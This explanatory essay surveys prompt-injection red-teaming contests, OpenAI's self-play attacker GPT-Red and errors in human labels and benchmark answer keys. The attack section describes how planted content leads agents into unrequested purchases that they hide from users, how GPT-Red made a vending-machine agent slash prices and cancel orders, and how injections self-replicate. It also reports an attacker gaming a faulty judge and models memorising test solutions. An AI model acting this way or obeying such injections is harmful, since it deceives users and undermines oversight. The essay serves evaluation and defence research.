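Red-teamers try to make a model give bad answers, while labelers and AI judges grade whatever answers it gives. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the first large collections of attacks on language models, with nearly 39,000 written by crowd workers. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which about 2,800 people wrote 600,000 prompts for ten set challenges. More recent contests focus on AI agents, which can send emails, edit files or make purchases, so a successful attack can do harm directly.

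### How an exercise works

The organiser first decides what the attacker controls and what counts as a failure. Suppose an agent is shopping on a pharmacy's website for the woman with back pain. The rules might let the attacker write one customer review on a page the agent will read, and nothing else. The attack succeeds if the agent orders a supplement she didn't ask for and doesn't mention the order in its reply.

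Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a contest with 41 scenarios of this kind. In each, the contestant wrote part of one email, file or web page, could see the whole conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which harmful action to cause. Real attackers rarely know so much, but contestants couldn't follow up after the agent's first response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

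In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI judge scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether the reply concealed the attack. Every score had to be above 7, a threshold based on earlier contests. In an older contest run by the security company Gray Swan, AI systems judged attacks first, and government experts reviewed appeals.

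People need to check at least some of an automated attacker's successes, because the attacker will exploit a faulty judge. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), one attacker learned to raise its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence it was supposed to break. The researchers verified all the attacks by hand before reporting them.

In adversarial training, developers put a successful attack back into the task where it worked and reward the model for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's job. They can also set some attacks aside to test later models.

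### What 1.8 million attempts showed

Gray Swan (2025) ran its contest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 anonymised models in 44 scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers paid $171,800 in prizes.

As with rare failures, if each independent attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 3.4%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 20 attempts.

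| Target | Success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Chance of success within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most resistant model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 1.47% | 47 | 77% |
| All models together | 3.4% | 20 | 97% |
| Least resistant model, Llama 3.3 70B | 6.49% | 11 | 99.9% |

Attempts are not independent, though, and some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attackers succeed in 6.8% of attempts on half the scenarios and never on the other half. The average is still 3.4%, but 100 attempts on each scenario would break only half of them. A skilled attacker, however, can do much better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure and reusing whatever works.

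Gray Swan counted each combination of model and scenario that a contestant broke, and the top five on the leaderboard all finished with exactly 924. That equals 44 scenarios on 21 models, so they had probably run out of combinations to break. They were ranked by speed. A model with a 1.47% rate took these contestants longer to break than one with a 6.49% rate, but it was not safe from them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the contest, describes a test set of 4,700 successful attacks. The researchers tried them on 19 models, including some not in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models.

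The paper also reports that indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Both rates are above the 3.4% overall average, so they must be based on a different count of attempts, perhaps only those that contestants submitted for judging. The choice of count makes a fourfold difference in the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, where 464 people made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

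### Why one success rate can't describe a model

Dziemian and colleagues' contest took place in late 2025 and tested 13 models. Contestants successfully attacked all of them, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

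The Opus 4.5 result also shows how badly the independence assumption can fail. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, they should have broken about 30 of the scenarios, but they broke 13. The successes were concentrated in a few scenarios where Opus 4.5 was much weaker than its average, and it may have been much stronger in the others.

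Skill was also concentrated among a few contestants. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes in wording. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four contestants each wrote all the attacks in a different family, so a contest without them might have made the models look safer.

An attack's success can also be partly luck. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, many failed against the same model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

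The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that helped with the analysis, points out this one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The pattern suggests that successful attacks on strong models exploit weaknesses that many models share. A few successes against the most resistant model may therefore be more useful to a developer than thousands against a weak one.

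Success rates can rise when a developer adds a defence. In a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter for suspicious text and 23.8% with it. The filter shouldn't make attacks work more often, so the difference probably comes from who made the attempts and what they had already learned.

Contest results also go out of date as models and attacks change. According to Reflection AI, Gray Swan repeated the later contest several times up to August 2026. A larger public contest now tests agents inside the software that companies run them in. This setup should be more realistic, because Dziemian and colleagues had asked companies to turn off their extra filters.

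### An attacker trained against its targets

Until recently, automated attackers lacked variety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that they often repeated known strategies or came up with new attacks that didn't work. In July 2026, the company introduced a much stronger attacker in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). The accompanying research paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains how attacker and defender models train against each other, a method called self-play:

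1. Software picks a task for the defender, a harmful goal for GPT-Red and one place where GPT-Red may write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it.
3. Programs and AI judges check that the final attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
4. The software inserts the attack into the task and lets the defender continue.
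5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models.

As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, which pushed it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't use it.

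OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the arena that Dziemian and colleagues had used. GPT-Red had not trained on any of the scenarios. OpenAI reports that it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people.

The 13% figure for humans is probably closer to how often an individual human attack worked. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios containing attacks by contestants, replaced those attacks with new ones from GPT-Red, and compared average success rates. The 13% is very unlikely to be the share of scenarios that people could break as a group, because contestants in the original contest together broke even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios.

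GPT-Red could also test its attacks on the target repeatedly before choosing one. When ordinary GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without access to the target, its attacks did about as well as the human ones. With access, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. So part of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from repeated tries and part from GPT-Red's special training. The human contestants could also try repeatedly, but the comparison doesn't show how a person would do with the same number of tries as GPT-Red.

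Further tests suggest that the training helped mainly with difficult targets. On ten tasks of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to improve. GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

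### Comparisons that people won

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. In the search, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations with up to 800 tries on each. People succeeded on all 29, usually with fewer tries.

But a combination counted as a human success if any of the more than 500 participants broke it, while the search had only one run. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller if the same combinations were hard on every run, but Nasr and colleagues expect more runs to help the search considerably.

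Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest therefore showed the strength of a large and varied group, and the typical contestant may well have been weaker than the search. Contestants also spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios, and nobody told them which defences they faced.

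In a different comparison in 2025, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The data covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a collection of AI security puzzles. *AIRTBench* (2025), which uses the same collection to test AI models, explains that solving a puzzle reveals a hidden string, called a flag, which a program can check. This suits automation because a script can try many variations and recognize success immediately. On certain creative puzzles, people working by hand were often about five times faster when they succeeded.

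The users chose their own methods, and only 5.2% of them (about 87 people) used automation. People who can write an attack script probably know more about security than the average user, so some of the 22-point gap may come from their skill rather than the script.

| Comparison | Human effort | Automated effort | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica arena, Wallace and colleagues | Attacks from an earlier public contest | Heavily trained model with repeated access to the target | People 13%, machine 84% |
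| 29 combinations, Nasr and colleagues | More than 500 contestants, any of whom could succeed | One search with up to 800 tries each | People 100%, machine 69% |
| The same 29, individual contestants | Best of the three people who tried them all | The same search | Person 75%, machine 69% |
| Crucible puzzles | Users working by hand | About 87 users who chose automation | Manual 47.6%, automated 69.5% |

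None of these comparisons gave people and machines equal time or money. GPT-Red also came nine months after *The Attacker Moves Second* and used far more computation than the search in that study, so the human victory on the 29 combinations is weak evidence of how people would compare with the best automated attackers now.

Automated attackers also no longer need a training run on OpenAI's scale to get good results. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that learns a library of strategies and applies it to new models without further training. With about ten tries per scenario, it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 42.9% of scenarios from the public arena. Contestants had succeeded in 1.0% of attempts on that model, a rate at which at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed only about 10% of the time. The test was probably small, since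 all of the attacker's reported success rates on these scenarios are multiples of 1/21.

A small trial by the AI company Faculty came closer to matching the time available to each method (Clarke, 2026, *Beyond manual red teaming*). Seven biology experts tested two open-weight models, once by hand and once with a tool that writes opening questions, carries on conversations and scores them for risk. The experts held a median of five conversations per session by hand, some of them up to 50 messages long, and generated hundreds with the tool.

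The experts generally gave the models higher risk scores when they used the tool, and they found significantly more willingness to help with dangerous requests in both models. They still preferred working by hand on creative questions and on those that needed fine judgment about biology, and not all of them trusted the automatic scores. The trial is only weak evidence about how much the tool helps, because it had seven participants and the tool's own developers ran it. Clarke cautions that the higher scores might partly reflect the set-up.

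### What training on attacks achieves

A model can learn to recognize the attacks in its training data without becoming much harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to let almost no attacks succeed. They designed attacks for each defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A fixed set of attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against one defence, a model trained to resist prompt injections, but an automated search for attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

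If a model is trained on a fixed collection of attacks, attackers can adapt their methods to the finished defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that developers need to search for new attacks during training, as self-play does. *AutoPI* (2026) proposes a red-teaming method that aims for substantially different attacks, because a high success rate can come from repeating a single trick, which teaches a model little.

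OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. At that rate, independent attempts would reach an even chance of success after about 1,400 tries. Other tests of GPT-5.6 give very different figures:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
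| Attacks by contestants in the 2025 arena | None, after correcting one grading error |
| New attempts by GPT-Red in the replica arena | Less than 4% |
| GPT-Red attacks from groups left out of training | From 11% to nearly 50% |

The last row includes GPT-Red's strongest attacks, along with tasks and whole subject areas that GPT-5.6 had not seen during adversarial training. Its results are therefore a better guide than the other rows to how the model would perform against an unfamiliar attacker. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors may account for some of the failures, and that a released product has safeguards beyond the model itself.

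GPT-5.6's resistance to every human attack from 2025 is less impressive than it sounds, because the contestants wrote those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had a similar advantage against GPT-Red, because OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6. A real attacker can study the released model before attacking it. A successor to GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 would probably find more weaknesses, and OpenAI reports that further self-play has already found new threats to existing models.

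The choice of attacker can change a result greatly. In Anthropic's coding test, a stronger version of the same automated attacker succeeded about six times as often. OpenAI's results are strong evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red much better than earlier models did. To learn how well it resists attackers in general, OpenAI would need to test it against people and programs that had no part in its training and could adapt their attacks to it.

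Resistance to attacks is also of little use if the model can no longer do its job, as with an agent that avoids instructions hidden in emails by ignoring every email. One filter that Nasr and colleagues tested reduced the search's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

GPT-Red's training discourages this kind of safety, because defenders earn a reward for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting attacks. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and says the model's normal abilities were unaffected. The company gives no figures for this, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss had to be for the tests to detect it.

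### Looking for a known harm

All these contests and comparisons define failure in advance. If the scenario is about ordering a supplement, a contestant who discovers that the pharmacy agent reveals other customers' prescriptions earns no points for it. Without fixed goals, the organisers couldn't score thousands of attempts in the same way or compare models fairly. The results therefore measure how well attackers find ways to cause a particular harm, and are much weaker evidence of whether they would recognise a new one.

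GPT-Red has the same restriction. During training, its goals were harms that OpenAI had already listed, such as leaking private data, and OpenAI also set its goal in the vending-machine test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack or situations that GPT-Red would miss.

Even within a known kind of harm, it is hard to say what counts as a discovery. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. But human contestants were already commonly using a very similar strategy in spring 2025, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. GPT-Red may have found the strategy independently and made it more effective.

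A later finding is closer to a new kind of harm. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red produced attacks that spread like a computer worm, with simulated agents copying them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such attacks. However, researchers had described AI worms as early as 2024, so people had already imagined this danger too.

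Open-ended red-teaming is more likely to find failures that nobody has listed. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, name the discovery of new risks as one of its purposes. The developer chooses outside testers with suitable knowledge and decides how much access and guidance to give them. Guidance that is too narrow would limit them to searching for known harms.

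A contest with fixed goals can miss harms that aren't on its list, as OpenAI's tests did before its sycophantic update. Such a contest could also have missed the models that broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. An organiser could offer prizes for unlisted harms, but people would have to judge each entry on its merits, and success rates would no longer be comparable between models.

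## Errors in human labels and the conditions in which labelers work

Training, AI judges and tests all rely on labels that somebody has recorded as correct. Researchers estimate how many of those labels are wrong by running audits, in which people relabel a sample of finished data and count how often the new labels differ from the old ones. When two labels differ, either labeler may have made a mistake, or the two may want different things from an answer.

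### One label in four

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from 2022 in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers by an early Anthropic chatbot. Im and Li estimate that more than 25% of its labels are noise, but the two studies they cite each report about 25%.

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their laboratory who knew one dataset well relabel 160 randomly chosen pairs of answers from it. They could call either answer better, both good or both bad, and the majority vote decided the label. They preferred the answer that the original labeler had rejected on 25% of the pairs, and called both answers bad on another 25%. With only 160 pairs, the true share of reversals could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%.

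In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reached the same figure without new human labels. They trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged their scores. The rejected answer had the higher average score in about 25% of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on the opposite label. To check this method, they had GPT-4 label a separate part of the data. Its labels matched the originals on 96% of the 500 pairs where the reward models scored the chosen answer furthest above the rejected one, and on 16% of the 500 where they scored it furthest below.

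Flipping the most doubtful labels also improved training. *RLTHF* used a reward model to pick out 25% of the HH-RLHF labels, and a language model trained with those labels flipped improved more than one trained on the original labels. But a reward model can't detect a mistake that most labelers share, because it learns the mistake from their labels. It may also treat an unusual preference as an error.

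Wang and colleagues cite a third figure, an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, again about one label in four (24.5%) would be wrong. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers would be wrong about 37% of the time.

So 25% is a reasonable estimate of how often a careful second opinion would reverse a label in this dataset. It would be a mistake to apply it to all human labels, because the chatbot was weak by current standards and many of its pairs consisted of two poor answers.

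### Wrong answers in the hardest tests

The label for a test question is the answer key or the program that checks the answer. Audits have found many faults in four tests that developers use to compare leading models.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 academic questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describe their own audits in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked the biology and chemistry questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

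SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro measure how well a model repairs or extends real software, using hidden tests to check the result. OpenAI discusses SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the corrections to that benchmark.

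| Test | Auditors and sample | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Students from leading US universities solved two samples of 200 questions | Experts disagreed with the key on an estimated 15.4% | Organisers removed or revised questions between the two rounds |
| The same, biology and chemistry | FutureHouse, using human reviewers and AI | About 29% wrong or misleading | FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set |
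| The same, all 2,500 questions | Outside experts, AI models and Alibaba's own experts | 668 sound, 1,143 flawed but repairable, 689 uncertain | Alibaba published the repaired questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least six engineers per task, on 138 of the 500 tasks | 59.4% of the 138 flawed | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Five engineers per task, on the 286 of 731 tasks that software had flagged | 249 broken, or 34.1% of all 731 | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test |
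| FrontierMath | The changelog doesn't name the auditors | Errors in 42% of problems | Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 |

The percentages measure different things. OpenAI's 59.4% covers only the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, which were those that its o3 model did not solve consistently. It found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500 if all the others are sound. That is still a lot, because three software engineers had independently reviewed every task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

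The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the request. One task was to write a tool that reads a certain kind of note in Python code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the request, so a model could write a working solution and still fail.

Alibaba's figures look much worse than the others, but they don't mean that three quarters of Humanity's Last Exam is wrong, because the uncertain group includes questions that may be sound but need a rarer specialist to check them. Zhai and colleagues report that eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the repairs, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer key had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up very roughly 18% to 33% of the exam, which is in line with the other audits. The gain may be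 slightly inflated, because the auditors used AI answers to help find suspicious questions and so were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when models' answers differed from it.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam object to some of the criticism. Their own review of health-related questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%, which would have been 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. They say that a lone reviewer may miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some questions draw on the question writer's own laboratory work. This is a fair defence of the question writers, but it also means that outsiders can't confirm some of the answers.

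### Why hard tests collect bad questions

The way people build hard tests encourages these errors. Contributors could submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam only if leading models failed it. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes that check, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed the check, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000.

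Human reviewers then had to find the errors, but the organisers did not expect them to check every solution in full, and The Decoder reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. The money attracted qualified people, but it may have tempted some to submit questions they hadn't checked properly, though the audits don't test this.

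### How a bad key distorts a comparison

Suppose that a test's answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions. Model A would answer 98% of questions correctly and model B 94%, so B makes three times as many mistakes. If neither model ever matches a wrong answer in the key, A scores 88.2% and B 84.6%. B appears to make only about 1.3 times as many mistakes, because most of the recorded mistakes for both models are on questions where the key is wrong.

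The ranking can also reverse. If B was trained on the test and reproduces 40% of the wrong answers in the answer key, it gains four points and scores 88.6%, ahead of the better model.

OpenAI found signs that models had already seen parts of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the request didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce another task's description and solution from little more than its identification number. A higher score may therefore just mean that a model has seen more of the test.

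The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, or about 587, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. So at least 105 of the passes came on broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. On others, the models may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement. Faulty tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

Errors don't always change how models rank. After the FrontierMath corrections, scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Wrong answer keys matter most when models' scores are close together or near the maximum. In FrontierMath's hardest tier, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. If the errors in all 19 affected the answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%.

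### Measuring agreement

Most preference data has no answer key, so developers often check it by having two people label the same items. As with AI judges, Cohen's kappa gives a fairer picture than the raw share on which they agree, because it allows for luck. Here two labelers have compared the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Second labeler chose A | Second labeler chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
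| First labeler chose A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First labeler chose B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80% of the pairs. Each chose A half the time, so by luck alone both would choose A on 25% of pairs and both would choose B on another 25%, which makes 50% chance agreement. The formula for kappa then gives:

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two people check 100 answers for dangerous advice, and each flags ten, but they never flag the same one. They still agree that 80 answers are safe, so their raw agreement is as high as that of the first pair of labelers. But the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is about −0.11, which reflects their lack of a common idea of what is dangerous.

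Kappa can also give a rough error rate. Suppose two labelers are equally accurate, make their errors independently, and choose between two labels that are each correct half the time. Kappa then equals (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of items each labels wrongly. Under these assumptions, a kappa of 0.6 means each labeler is wrong about 11% of the time.

Kappa measures agreement, so it can't be used to detect a mistake that all the labelers share. Auditors also disagree with one another. The three people who relabeled HH-RLHF had a kappa of 0.46, on a version of the measure for more than two labelers. Some of the reversals they reported are probably their own errors, although taking the majority vote will have removed many of these.

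### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Some of the labels in HH-RLHF are plainly wrong. In one conversation, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other suggestions. The original labeler rejected an answer that suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together, and chose one that offers to invent a board game.

Other pairs have no right answer. A user wants a program that will read e-books aloud. One reply asks about the budget and the other recommends products straight away. Yeh and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in pairs like this, where their three relabelers did not agree with each other:

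| Cause | Share of the low-agreement pairs |
|---|---|
| Same criteria, but different ideas of how bad a fault is | 37% |
| Different criteria, such as speed or precision | 29% |
| A question that depends on personal taste | 28% |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | 4% |
| A plain mistake by the original labeler | 2% |

When an original label is obviously wrong, the relabelers will usually agree that it is wrong, so the pair won't appear in this group. The 2% therefore doesn't mean that plain mistakes are rare in the whole dataset.

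Labelers can also disagree in consistent ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who each decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained why. Agreement between pairs of labelers was low (kappa of 0.31 to 0.41), but one person regularly chose "neither" more often than the others, and another more often found a contradiction. A program given a single label and its explanation could identify which of the four had written it 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it averaged 50 of a person's labels and explanations, it was right 96% of the time.

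Random mistakes wouldn't produce a pattern like that. Chen and colleagues treat the differences as valid human variation, and often they probably are. But a labeler who has misunderstood the instructions will also be consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that the labels reflect a legitimate opinion.

Majority voting works well for independent mistakes, but when labelers differ in opinion, adding more of them makes the result a less accurate measure of what people want. If 60% of users prefer an immediate recommendation and 40% prefer a follow-up question, the majority of a panel of five random labelers will choose the recommendation 68% of the time. With 101 labelers, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. A reward model trained on the larger panels' verdicts would predict that almost everyone prefers the recommendation.

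For questions of taste, a developer should therefore keep each labeler's vote and, if possible, the reason for it. For a fact such as ibuprofen's effect on blood pressure, it makes more sense to find someone who knows the answer. Many comparisons involve both taste and fact. If one reply is kinder and the other is more accurate, a single vote can't show whether the labeler missed the error or noticed it and cared more about kindness.

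The labeling form can also create noise. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks for help robbing a neighbour, and both replies offer advice on how to do it. The original labeler had to choose one, and the dataset recorded the choice as a preference. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding "both are good" and "both are bad" as options. A developer could then leave out pairs marked "both are bad" or write a better answer.

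### Being right once and being right every time

Simple questions with definite answers leave little room for opinion, so they can be used to measure how often people make mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each question on their own, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. They were wrong 9.2% of the time on the 136 questions in the final test, and a reviewer attributed every error to the person, not the question.

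Even that figure makes people look more accurate than they were, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Across all 315 original questions, people were wrong 19.7% of the time, though some of those questions were faulty.

The exam is mainly meant to measure whether models are reliable. Each of the 136 questions has three variants with different names or a different layout, making a family of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five models averaged 85.8%.

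If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher, so the model must be answering most families of questions correctly every time and making repeated errors on a few. This pattern, which an ordinary score of 97% doesn't show, helps in deciding where people should check the model's work. The human participants weren't tested for the same pattern, since each of them answered a question only once.

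Measuring reliability in this way requires an answer key with very few errors. If 2% of the prompts had wrong keys, a perfect model would lose two points on single tries but could lose eight on the 16-answer measure, because one wrong key makes the model fail the whole family. This helps explain why the final audit was so strict. Of the 251 families that had passed the human test, Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong keys, unfaithful variants or grading problems.

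To check for unfair failures, they also had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that the AI judge had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly acceptable. This review couldn't find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

### From crowd workers to professionals

InstructGPT relied on screened contractors, but developers now also hire people for their expertise. *Humans in the machine* (2026), a report by the Turkish news outlet Bianet, describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Some of this work pays $150 an hour or more.

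At that rate, the roughly 2,000 hours of expert comparisons that GDPval needs for each model would cost about $300,000. Having a second group repeat the work would double that cost. High pay for experts therefore makes it more tempting to rely on one opinion per item, or to have experts write grading criteria once and let an AI judge apply them.

Sound preference labels can outweigh one bad comparison, but if a pharmacist writes a grading criterion that rewards the wrong advice about ibuprofen, the judge will apply it to every answer the model gives to that question. The audits of test questions suggest that experts could make such mistakes, because writing an answer key is similar to writing grading criteria, and specialists had written or reviewed most of the faulty questions.

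Bianet describes the work as precarious despite the pay, with even the most qualified people treated as expendable. Many of the workers have few better options. The workforce includes professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who already have a full-time job. Insecure workers might rush, or avoid reporting that a task makes no sense. Bianet's account makes this a reasonable worry, but it doesn't measure label quality.

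Another risk is that labelers use AI to do the labeling. Projects have different rules about this. Kelly and colleagues banned language models, web search and even copying and pasting. Skywork let its labelers consult AI assistants. For the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI asked engineers to form their own view of each task before looking at the AI's analysis.

Labelers can produce better labels when they use AI openly, but when they use it secretly, the developer pays for an independent human check and gets another AI opinion. If three labelers all paste a question into the same chatbot, their agreement, as measured by kappa, will rise, even though all three will repeat any mistake the chatbot makes. Measuring agreement therefore can't detect secret use. Test questions that current models are known to get wrong would be more useful, though the developer would have to keep replacing them as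 the models improve.

### Which conditions change the labels

The best evidence is about labelers' tools. In Skywork's experiment, the same people produced much more useful labels when they had search engines and AI assistants. Law students also did better with an assistant that linked its advice to the original documents.

Expert reviewers can still miss errors. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, and expert mathematicians vetted FrontierMath, yet both benchmarks contained errors. How reviewers are asked to check the work may matter more than their credentials. The later SWE-bench audit used at least six engineers per task, had a second team confirm each reported fault, and concentrated on tasks that a capable model kept failing. The audit can't show which of these changes helped most.

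People still found problems that an AI-assisted review missed. Engineers identified 249 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 200 in a review by AI agents where a researcher made the final judgment. Engineers most often blamed weak tests on 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Weak tests are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong when an incomplete solution passes. But the engineers may also have been too quick to call a task broken, and there is no independent answer key to check the audit against.

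The evidence on workload, pay and job security is much weaker. *RLTHF* attributes errors in public preference data partly to labelers' heavy workload, but its experiments don't compare heavy workloads with light ones. The label audits don't compare people on different pay or contracts either. A company that employs labelers could test for these effects fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to different pay rates, deadlines or contract lengths, mixing in questions with carefully checked answers, and comparing how many of these questions each group gets wrong.

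## Failures in released models and who noticed them

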